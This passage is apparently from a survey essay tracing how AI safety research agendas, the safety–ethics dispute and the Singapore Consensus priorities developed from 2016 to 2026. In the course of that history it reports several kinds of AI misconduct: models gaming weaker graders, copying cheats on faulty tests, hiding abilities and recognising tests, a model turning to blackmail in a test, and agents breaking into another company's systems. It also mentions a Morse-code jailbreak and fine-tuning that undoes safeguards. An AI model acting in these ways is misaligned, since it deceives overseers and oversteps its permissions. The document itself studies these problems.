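Scalable oversight kept its name in most places, although Shah and colleagues call it amplified oversight. Its meaning has moved further. In *Concrete Problems* the difficulty was slow feedback, whereas researchers now worry more about feedback that is wrong. Anthropic compares the system to a student whose tests come from a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed. Let R be the mark the teacher gives and R\* the mark the answer deserves. A student who can predict the error,

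*R − R\**,

can look for answers where it is large, and more marking by the same teacher will only give the student more practice. This was Taylor and colleagues' concern about the plagiarised story, so the name now in use comes from *Concrete Problems* while the problem is closer to the one in MIRI's second agenda.

Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person would give after understanding all the system's reasons and reflecting without limit. One of their proposals is a form of debate between two copies of a model. Vaid's AI reviewer missed only one cheat in 172, which shows that an AI can already give a supervisor effective help. But the rule was explicit and the reviewer could see the forbidden code, so it did not have to judge work beyond its understanding.

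Distributional shift is still a prominent problem, but it now goes by several names. Ji and colleagues give it one of their four main headings and ask whether a system keeps its good behaviour in new conditions, leaving aside whether it keeps its skill. Shah and colleagues put it under "robust training", which widens the training data to include cases where the model fails. Anthropic has no heading for it, but raises the problem when it asks whether a model's personality affects how it acts in unfamiliar situations and whether a monitor trained on artificial examples will recognise real ones. Many researchers now talk about generalisation, meaning what a model will do in cases its training did not cover.

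*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows why the newer word suits language models. Developers train a model partly by having it imitate answers from another model, its teacher. Deleting the answers that display a bad habit is the obvious way to prevent it, but this often works badly. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the company's Gemini model with an open model called Olmo. Gemini tended to get confused about dates, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For both habits, they found small sets of prompts where taking the answers from a different teacher removed the habit, but dropping the prompts did not. The 2016 robot washed a pet with soap because it had never encountered a pet, whereas these habits come from the training itself. Nobody can find them by reading the data, and Engels and Nanda still do not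 know which features of the data pass them on.

The older kind of robustness has partly improved as models have grown. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 language models on mathematical problems with errors planted in partly completed reasoning. Calculation errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60% but affected larger models much less. Unit conversion errors remained difficult for models of every size.

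### Side effects and safe exploration

None of the four agendas has a main heading for negative side effects or safe exploration. In 2016, researchers working on side effects looked for a formula that would penalise a robot for changing a room. A language model that only answers questions does not physically change a room, so such a formula was less useful.

The problem of harmful side effects returned when companies began to build agents out of language models. Anwar and colleagues point out that instructions in ordinary language leave much of what a person wants unsaid, so an agent may do harm while carrying them out. Shah and colleagues suggest training a system to check with its user before it does anything important and irreversible. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", and "overreach" is probably the nearest current name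 for harmful side effects. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face to finish a task did harm in pursuit of a goal, like the robot that breaks the vase.

Safe exploration has lost the most attention. In 2016 the leading learning systems began with no knowledge and improved by trial and error, which is dangerous when the system is flying a helicopter. A language model learns first from text, where its errors break nothing, and most of its later trial and error takes place inside software. *Concrete Problems* was about the damage a system does while it experiments, but Shah and colleagues focus on what it learns from experimenting. A system that tries fewer things in training is less likely to discover reward hacking, but it is also less likely to find creative solutions. The Google run fits this concern, since signs of hacking became more common as training went on. The older problem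 could easily return, because Shah and colleagues list training after release among their methods, and an agent that learns on a company's live systems can break them.

### What joined the list

Dangerous-capability evaluations became a research problem because the maker of a language model has to find out what it can do, whereas the maker of a cleaning robot already roughly knows. In the procedure Shah and colleagues describe, researchers work out which skills an attacker would need, write tasks that require them, and choose a score above which misuse becomes plausible. They then prepare safeguards before a model is likely to reach that score. A low score supports the simplest argument for safety, that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues expect that this argument may soon stop applying to misaligned systems. In 2026 Google tested whether Argon could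 help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, among other dangers.

A low test score is reassuring only if the model did its best. For this reason, researchers added evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, to the list of problems. Google's report discusses it together with deliberate underperformance. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical agent that behaves well until training ends. Research on the subject had grown by 2025, when the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed 11 papers on whether models understand their situation and nine on whether they hide their abilities.

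*Concrete Problems* did not cover misuse, but misuse is hard to exclude when the same model can help one biologist design a vaccine and another make a pathogen. Shah and colleagues give misuse the same standing as misalignment, and the two require different defences. Developers defend against misuse by monitoring for dangerous requests and limiting who may use the most capable models.

Both of those defences require the developer to keep the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Anwar and colleagues report that some researchers think language models may soon be too dangerous to release in this way, at least at first, while others want governments to establish how much risk open models add beyond existing tools such as web search. Open models also support safety research, including Vaid's look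 inside Llama and Engels and Nanda's comparison with Olmo, so restricting them would make some problems on the list harder to study.

Agents brought further problems, because they can do more harm than systems that only talk, and they are harder to supervise. Anwar and colleagues also warned in 2024 that making each agent safe individually would not make a group of them safe. They thought agents built on the same model might all fail in the same way, or collude. Vaid's experiments show another way a group can become unsafe, in which one agent gets past a check and this changes what the others do.

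The last addition to the list is safety work done by AI. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could not safely hand to machines. Ji and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then multiply its work with vast computing power. Shah and colleagues regard automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as their main aim. They think it may be necessary because, if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become so fast that people have little time to notice new dangers. Google reported in 2026 that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole.

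Like Soares and Fallenstein, AI control researchers suspect that a machine may have a motive to deceive its makers. They therefore study how a developer can prevent serious harm from a system that may be misaligned, without relying on alignment having worked. Both company agendas and Google's 2026 report have headings for AI control, but neither academic agenda does.

### Access to models and the force of argument

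Research agendas from a Chinese university, a large academic group and two rival companies now have much in common. This may be because their researchers gained access to the same kind of system, or because they persuaded one another. If access mattered more, problems that researchers can test on language models should have gained attention, and other problems should have lost it even if nobody had refuted the arguments for working on them.

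Anwar and colleagues leave out agent foundations because it falls outside their scope, while Shah and colleagues call it a worthwhile bet over a longer period. Both groups say they favour problems on which people can make progress now, and Shah and colleagues explicitly prefer areas that already have empirical support. Neither group argues that MIRI was mistaken, and nobody showed that safe exploration was unimportant.

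Access also changed how researchers treat older ideas. In 2019 nobody could say whether networks contained mesa-optimizers. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to the network. One theory is that they do this by running a learning procedure of their own. Anwar and colleagues report that networks of the same type can run such procedures on simple statistical problems, and one proof shows that a network with 2L layers can imitate L steps of the standard training method on a small network. It is still unclear whether models trained on ordinary language do anything like this, but the question is narrower than in 2019, and researchers can now answer parts of it by experiment.

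But much of the overlap is older than the models. Everitt and colleagues found the same problems recurring across agendas in 2018, and the arguments for scalable oversight and deceptive alignment had been published by 2019. Some of the overlap also comes from shared authors. Everitt and Krakovna helped write Google DeepMind's agenda, and Samuel Albanie worked on both that agenda and Anwar's. Researchers seem to have identified many of the problems on the list by argument, and access to models then determined which of them grew into larger areas of research.

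Access to models has done less to settle the dispute about whether today's models are a good guide to later ones. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that abilities will not make large sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. They need this assumption to expect that tests on one generation of models will reveal the problems of the next. The commentary *On Google's Safety Plan* adds that continuous progress can still be very fast.

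Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. According to the paper, qualitative arguments still dominate this subject, and measurements offer "common ground" for testing them. The co-authors could work on the method together without agreeing on its importance. According to a note in the paper, the agenda and the broader judgements about how such work would reduce risk belong to the Apollo authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the others.

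If researchers choose problems based on the models they can access, they may be studying what current models make easy to study. Vaid's experiments give this worry some support. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so a small artificial detail made a large difference. Vaid had also expected approval to drive the copying, but the experiments showed that many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

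The difficulty is greatest for scalable oversight, because people who cannot judge a system's work cannot easily tell whether their oversight has succeeded. Researchers therefore study stand-ins for this situation. In a 2023 experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers trained GPT-4 on feedback from GPT-2, a much weaker model, to see whether GPT-4 would copy GPT-2's mistakes or outperform it. They could measure the outcome because they had the correct answers, which a developer will not have when using the method for work beyond human judgement.

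## The dispute over what counts as AI safety, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* came out, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial inequalities in software that American courts used when deciding whom to hold before trial. The investigation drew attention to a different group of researchers, who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI and have their own conference, FAccT. They work mostly on harm that automated decisions already cause. Many of the agendas described so far leave out such harm or treat it as a side issue, and people have argued ever since about whether it counts as a safety problem.

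*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) says that AI safety and fair machine learning "lack a common origin". Researchers in the two fields also ask different questions when they judge a system. Suppose a court buys a program that predicts which defendants will fail to return for trial. An AI safety researcher would ask whether the program can learn what people want from it. A fairness researcher would ask how its mistakes are distributed across groups, and whether that distribution meets a standard the court already accepts. Some of these standards conflict mathematically, so someone has to choose between them on moral grounds.

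### Accidents outside the laboratory

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. One of their examples for safe exploration was the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car hit her during a test drive on public roads. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. This resembles the gridworld in which the supervisor is absent. But Uber's managers had a way to check on their operators and rarely used it, and US accident investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

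In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The car met the technical requirement that people be able to interrupt it, because the driver could have taken over. But the driver had come to rely on the system without understanding its limits, and did not intervene.

Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson as their example for scalable oversight. A cancer centre in Houston hoped to use it to recommend treatment, and invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from being trained on patients' records, so it was trained on official guidelines and published studies instead. Regulators then approved an unusually effective drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too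 few to change Watson's predictions. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on a real patient.

The two crashes are good evidence that a safety mechanism can work as designed and still save no one. They do not show that researchers chose the wrong technical problems, because a better detector might have saved the woman in Tempe no matter how careless the managers were.

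Raji and Dobbe's example for side effects raises a more basic objection. A Netflix contest to improve its recommendations exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a lawsuit. The company got the better recommendations it wanted, but other people were harmed. *Concrete Problems* covered only results that the designer did not expect, and it excluded privacy. Raji and Dobbe therefore want the people a system affects to help decide what counts as safe. They also count the harm done in building a system, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label disturbing images. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) later made a related criticism of the International AI Safety Report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example similar to the Netflix contest: making an image recognition system more accurate, or less biased, can also make it better at surveillance.

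### Companies, funders and the word "safety"

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took the argument to a wider audience with *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, in which researchers study a system together with the people and institutions around it. Their example suggests that companies treated present harm as separate and less important. It is weaker evidence that research on future systems led to the cuts, because a company looking for savings might have made them anyway.

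The underlying worry is that work on improbable disasters takes limited talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community behind the field in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They concluded that its members are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" (quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini). This shared outlook can influence whose work gets attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments on a present-day model while only one presents them as a way to make future systems safer. Researchers who already believe in the danger are the most likely to add that claim. If funders and reviewers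 look for it, they will favour people who share their outlook over others who did the same work.

The critics disagree about the remedy. In a November 2023 speech, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety broadly to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was still uneasy because the speech tied policy to the idea of safe AI. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, warn scholars against lending legitimacy to the way companies use the word. They would rather talk about accountability, equity and justice, so a broader definition of safety would not meet their objection.

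### The case for a separate field

Raji and Dobbe want researchers to learn from real cases, but studying past cases cannot reveal a kind of failure that has not happened yet, and people who want a separate field worry most about such failures. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that if AIs are more capable than people and do not want to obey them, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". The court's program has no plans of its own and cannot detect when someone is testing it. A researcher could study it for years without seeing it behave well only until training ends, as the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' grid does.

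This argument was stronger in 2016, when nobody had a system that might behave that way. Models now often recognise tests, and AI agents have broken into another company's systems. Such failures still justify concern, but they no longer justify keeping the field separate from research on real accidents.

Another argument, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is practical. An engineer told to make a model more just may have no idea what to change in its training. After Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent discrimination there. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote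 both men as worried that a field with so many tasks would become overloaded and ill-defined. Albergotti's comparison is a good argument for dividing the work only because the United States has another agency that deals with discrimination.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, raises the same difficulty with the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. The proceedings define safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does. Exhaust fumes would count under that definition, although the engineer who designs the brakes can do nothing about them.

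### What the term ought to mean

Harding and Kirk-Giannini approach the dispute by asking which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They want one that explains why the field's central projects belong together and helps to reduce harm. They compare their own definition, which covers all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, with two narrower ones. The "Catastrophic Conception" focuses on catastrophes from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each is.

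Those who favour a broader definition think both narrower ones separate problems that belong together. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing such material. A definition limited to catastrophes would hide this common cause, and one limited to engineering would exclude work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, one of the field's oldest questions.

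Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the effects on harm by imagining three research communities. The one with the broad definition ranks every project by how much harm it should prevent. The one concerned with catastrophes gives present harm a low priority, however easy it would be to prevent, and the one limited to engineering does the same to work that uses other methods. They conclude that the broad community would prevent the most harm. They argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority there, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not prevent more, but offer no estimate.

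The broad community does best in this comparison because it ranks projects correctly, but no one would learn to do that from a broad definition. Ines and Paul had identical lists of problems and still disagreed about where to put ten researchers. The comparison also considers each community on its own. A cancer institute does nothing wrong by ignoring heart disease if other hospitals treat it, and a narrow field of AI safety might do little damage if ethics researchers had enough money and influence of their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly answer this by arguing that governments consult experts on AI safety and may not hear from people outside the field.

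Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people AI has harmed, unless that work also aims to reduce harm. These subjects are close to the ones that De and colleagues want to put first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini still recommend that AI companies stop having separate teams for ethics and safety.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli respond to this kind of proposal by tracing how the meaning of safety has changed, without defending any definition. They use the idea of "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam coined for the way words about harm come to cover new kinds of thing and milder cases of the old kind. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It now includes shunning a colleague at work and acts that nobody intended as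 bullying.

They start from a common definition in safety science, the study of how to prevent accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that safety in AI has since expanded to include new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder ones, such as the effect of chatbots on people's moods.

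On this account, both camps have stretched the word "safety". This criticism is less convincing for existential risk, since an event that killed everyone would be the greatest possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli class existential risk as new partly because it also includes the loss of human control over the future.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the wider meaning of safety. In many industries a developer must write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If safety can mean many things, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers. But they also warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the word "operationally meaningless". Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that their definition does exclude some things. The warning still matters for regulators, who must decide how much risk is acceptable.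 Fearnley and Habli point out that existing laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it very hard to say which risks cause it.

Both pairs of authors worry about "safetywashing", but for opposite reasons. Fearnley and Habli fear that if people confuse safety with other good qualities, a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a developer with a narrow definition can talk about safety while resisting regulation. Companies could do either, so this worry does not favour one definition over the other.

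Some researchers are still narrowing the definition of AI safety while others widen it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, limit safety to unintended harm and leave deliberate attacks to security. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, want safety to include harm to people's emotional lives and relationships. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, deliberately uses a narrow definition to classify research papers. The stated reason is that this definition determines which risks make companies act under their own safety frameworks. Harms outside it may be just as serious, but they do not trigger those procedures.

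### What peer-reviewed papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research on AI safety. They worried that identifying the field with existential risk would drive some researchers away and make people who doubt predictions of that risk resist all safety measures. In November 2023 they searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that did not focus on AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a narrow use. They read the remaining 383 and sorted them by the risks each addressed.

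| Rank by number of papers | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | Training data with wrong labels |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can follow |
| 3 | System misspecification | Mistaken requirements for what a system should do |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | Goals that differ from human preferences |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | Agents that break safety limits while learning |
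| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Poisoned training data |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction |

Only some papers in the smallest class discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, though they did not want to play down existential risk.

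The ranking depends partly on the search. "Robust" is a standard word for statistical methods that tolerate bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on noise. Requiring a safety motive reduces this problem but does not remove it. The search also missed most preprints and all the online forums where much of the debate about existential risk takes place. The classes describe types of risk rather than researchers' reasons for studying them, so papers on mesa-optimizers are in the fourth class even though many people study the subject because they fear a catastrophe. The review is good evidence that a large body of published safety research has little to do with human extinction, but it cannot show what share of the whole field that research makes up.

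### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the safety and ethics communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They gave each paper a score:

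*score = safety terms / (safety terms + ethics terms)*

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety and one with a score of 0 as pure ethics. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 in between. Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and obtained a network of 4,564 people.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community. If authors had chosen their partners at random, about half would have been. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

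These percentages need care, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had mixed records. A co-written paper appears on both authors' records, so someone with an all-safety record cannot have collaborated with someone with an all-ethics one. For 17% of collaborations to cross the divide, the calculation must have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors. The figures also imply that there was no third group. For every 100 collaborations between safety authors, there were about 77 between ethics authors and 36 across the divide, which puts 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, within the two groups. The result therefore depends on how Roytburg and Miller sorted the mixed authors, who make up just over half the network, and they do not explain this.

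Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who link the safety and ethics communities. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% for 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, who would connect almost any two groups in the network.

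Another of their tests suggests a fairly modest separation. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The method leaves out journals, most company reports and preprints, so it misses much of the work on both sides. It also misses links between researchers who use each other's results but don't write papers together. For example, if a fairness researcher examined a hiring program with tools that safety researchers developed for looking inside models, the network would show no link between them.

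Some researchers have tried to bring the two communities together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped organise at Stanford in November 2023, where people from both could talk. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly. If a model did well on one requirement and badly on the other, its developers would have to decide which mattered more.

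## Priority lists by governments, funders and international panels, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of the most advanced AI systems. This became the International AI Safety Report. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced a state institute to study and test such systems, and other countries later set up their own.

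State institutes could not study everything that declarations mentioned, because they had limited staff and might get only a short time with a new model before its release. They had to decide, for example, whether to test a model first for its ability to help make bioweapons or for deception. The institutes also had reason to agree with one another, since a company selling one model in many countries could otherwise face different tests in each. By April 2025, staff from institutes in Britain, France, Japan, Korea and Singapore were contributing to a joint list of research priorities.

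The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, assesses the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm may follow and how well safeguards work. It is useful to researchers mainly as a guide to what is still unknown. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) quotes its passage on the chance that people lose control of AI systems. According to that passage, experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough for this to happen, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought the harm severe enough to deserve attention.

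The Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on a new risk may adopt a measure that proves unnecessary or useless, while one that waits for clear evidence may act too late. This is a good reason to gather evidence sooner, but the Report is an assessment, so it does not set out which studies to fund first. Singapore's government organised an attempt to set such priorities.

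### The first Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft list. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An eight-member planning committee had prepared the draft. It included Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had co-written the 2015 priorities document.

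The committee started from the International AI Safety Report and added proposals from other frameworks, of which the 2025 edition names 13. These include work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British institute and the US standards agency NIST, and the survey by Anwar and colleagues. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues had compiled a list from other people's lists and found groups using different names for related problems. The committee had this problem and also the reverse, with sources using the same names for different things. It reported "a variety of non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes". It did not choose among them, but included a glossary and explained that this recorded only the committee's own use of each term.

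The entry on alignment shows what this approach leaves out. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its makers or operators intended. According to the document, scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research uses a shorter definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which researchers can at least test. But the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' grid, which goes to corner A until training ends, behaves as intended for as long as anyone is checking. The shorter definition omits motive, which was the whole of Christiano's definition. The document later lists defining and measuring the goals of AI systems as a research problem.

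The document groups problems by when people can act on them, under the headings of risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. One problem is measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to someone attempting a harmful task. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 20 of 100 complete it without. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but only for those novices and that procedure. Working out how well such a figure applies to real conditions is part of metrology, the science of measurement. The document describes existing measurements of AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. Tests can also miss a danger. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code.

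Another problem in this area is how outsiders can inspect a company's model. Ideally, the inspectors could not see the model's parameters, which are worth stealing, and the company could not see which tests they ran, since it might then train the model to pass them. The document considers such arrangements possible, but they still have to be built, and how much access each kind of test requires still has to be settled.

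Development follows the steps of ordinary engineering. Designers specify what a system should do, check that this is what people need, build the system and verify that it meets the specification. The document phrases the two checks as "did I build the right system?" and "did I build the system right?", the distinction Russell and colleagues drew in 2015 between validity and verification. Reward hacking is treated as a specification problem. Building includes the problem of making safeguards resist tampering, since a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data were often enough to undo them. Formal proof comes under verification, and the document acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

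Control covers what people do once a system exists, such as watching for misuse, switching the system off or tracing which agent did what. The hardest problems, which include scalable oversight, containment, corrigibility and agent foundations, concern systems that may try to undermine control. The document cites Ashby's law, the principle from the study of control systems that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If the law applies here, human supervision has limits even with help from AI.

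The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons is part of development if it belongs to the system, and part of control if it monitors the system from outside. The document uses this example to explain the overlap, in a caption that appears to have the area numbers wrong.

The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", research that competing companies or countries could share without losing much. Boeing and Airbus, for example, collaborate on safety information. AI companies might similarly share their risk thresholds or records of serious incidents, but better methods of drawing dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive. Whether rivals could share the research is a sensible test of what an international document can achieve, but it doesn't measure how much harm a problem could cause,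 and the research they are willing to share may not be the most important.

### The 2026 edition

People from 13 countries attended the second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition appeared in July. The contributors included staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which had been on the 2025 list.

The largest change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which deals with failures and misuse that get past every safeguard. In 2025 it was a single paragraph at the end of the area on control. The stated reason for expanding it is that growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. The new area covers better screening of DNA orders, faster repair of software flaws, shared incident reports and public education about AI scams. It also includes methods for tracing AI-generated pictures and identifying agents, which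 were previously in the area on control.

The 2026 edition lists three priorities as critical in light of the past year. One is preventing and withstanding misuse, above all cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. New models had suddenly increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws before attackers use them.

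Another is the safety of open-weight models, which were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. The edition reports some progress. The best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge could now withstand several hundred steps of hostile retraining. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did.

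The remaining priority is testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in their safety tests, so their staff may struggle to understand how the supervision works. Nobody can yet verify that the supervising systems are aligned.

These three were chosen for what had changed since 2025, and the edition does not describe any scoring or vote. A serious problem could therefore be left out because little about it had changed in that time. The edition also suggests that research may not be the main obstacle for some of the harms it includes. It says the science on child safety is comparatively mature, but common standards and their adoption by companies are missing.

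The table compares the headings of the two editions.

| Area in 2026 | Heading in 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Audits and benchmarks; dangerous capabilities and propensities | Merged, with new material on evaluation awareness and worst cases |
| Risk assessment | Downstream impact; secure evaluation; system safety; loss of control | Kept |
| Risk assessment | Metrology | No heading |
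| Development | Specification for one person; specification for many | Merged |
| Development | Training data; truthfulness; avoiding hazardous capabilities | Kept |
| Development | Robustness | Split into resistance to attack and safer open-weight models |
| Development | Targeted editing of models | No heading |
| Development | Safety guaranteed by design; formal verification | Merged |
| Development | Robustness testing | Renamed red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave |
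| Development | Interpretability | Widened to include the psychology of models |
| Development | Model organisms | No heading |
| Development | None | New: safer agents; interaction between agents |
| Control | Conventional monitoring and intervention | Kept, and now includes reading a model's written reasoning |
| Control | Control of AGI and superintelligence | Kept for "highly capable" systems, without headings for containment, corrigibility or agent foundations |
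| Societal resilience | Ecosystem monitoring; resilience research | Became an area of their own |

Most of the headings survive under the same or similar names, although AI systems changed a great deal over the year. The additions are easy to explain, since companies had begun to deploy agents widely. The removals are harder to interpret. The 2025 edition described model organisms as important and cited a survey that found them under-represented in research, but the 2026 edition has no heading for them and gives no reason. Corrigibility partly survives in another form. The 2025 edition listed theoretical research on why an agent might resist being switched off, while the 2026 edition cites experiments that measure whether current models do resist, and lists them under the assessment of loss-of-control risk.

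A companion report on agents to the 2026 edition lists practices instead of research problems. Its ten principles for managing agents' risks include traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The best supported is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a program only the access it needs. For an agent, the access should also change with the task. An agent that books a flight might be allowed to read one calendar and spend up to £300, and lose both permissions once it has the ticket. Government bodies in Singapore and China recommend least privilege, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published ways of applying it.

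This is closer to agreement on methods than anything in the main document. The rule had worked well in ordinary software long before anyone applied it to agents, and an engineer can check whether an agent has access to a file without knowing anything about its motives. The companion report found much less settled practice for groups of interacting agents and describes its findings as exploratory.

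### What the consensus covers

The organisers said in advance that they hoped to find consensus. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page about the 2025 meeting, gives the meeting's goal as "identifying and prioritising" research areas and says that the document aims "to demonstrate substantial consensus". The meeting was therefore not a neutral test of whether consensus existed. However, people from competing companies and rival states put their names to the result when they could have declined.

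Neither Singapore edition describes a vote, and neither records which proposals drew objections in the rounds of comment or how the writers responded. The 2026 edition mentions "productive points of discussion" where people disagreed, but does not list them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether everyone supported a given problem or simply no one opposed it. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, describes the range of its experts' opinions on loss of control.

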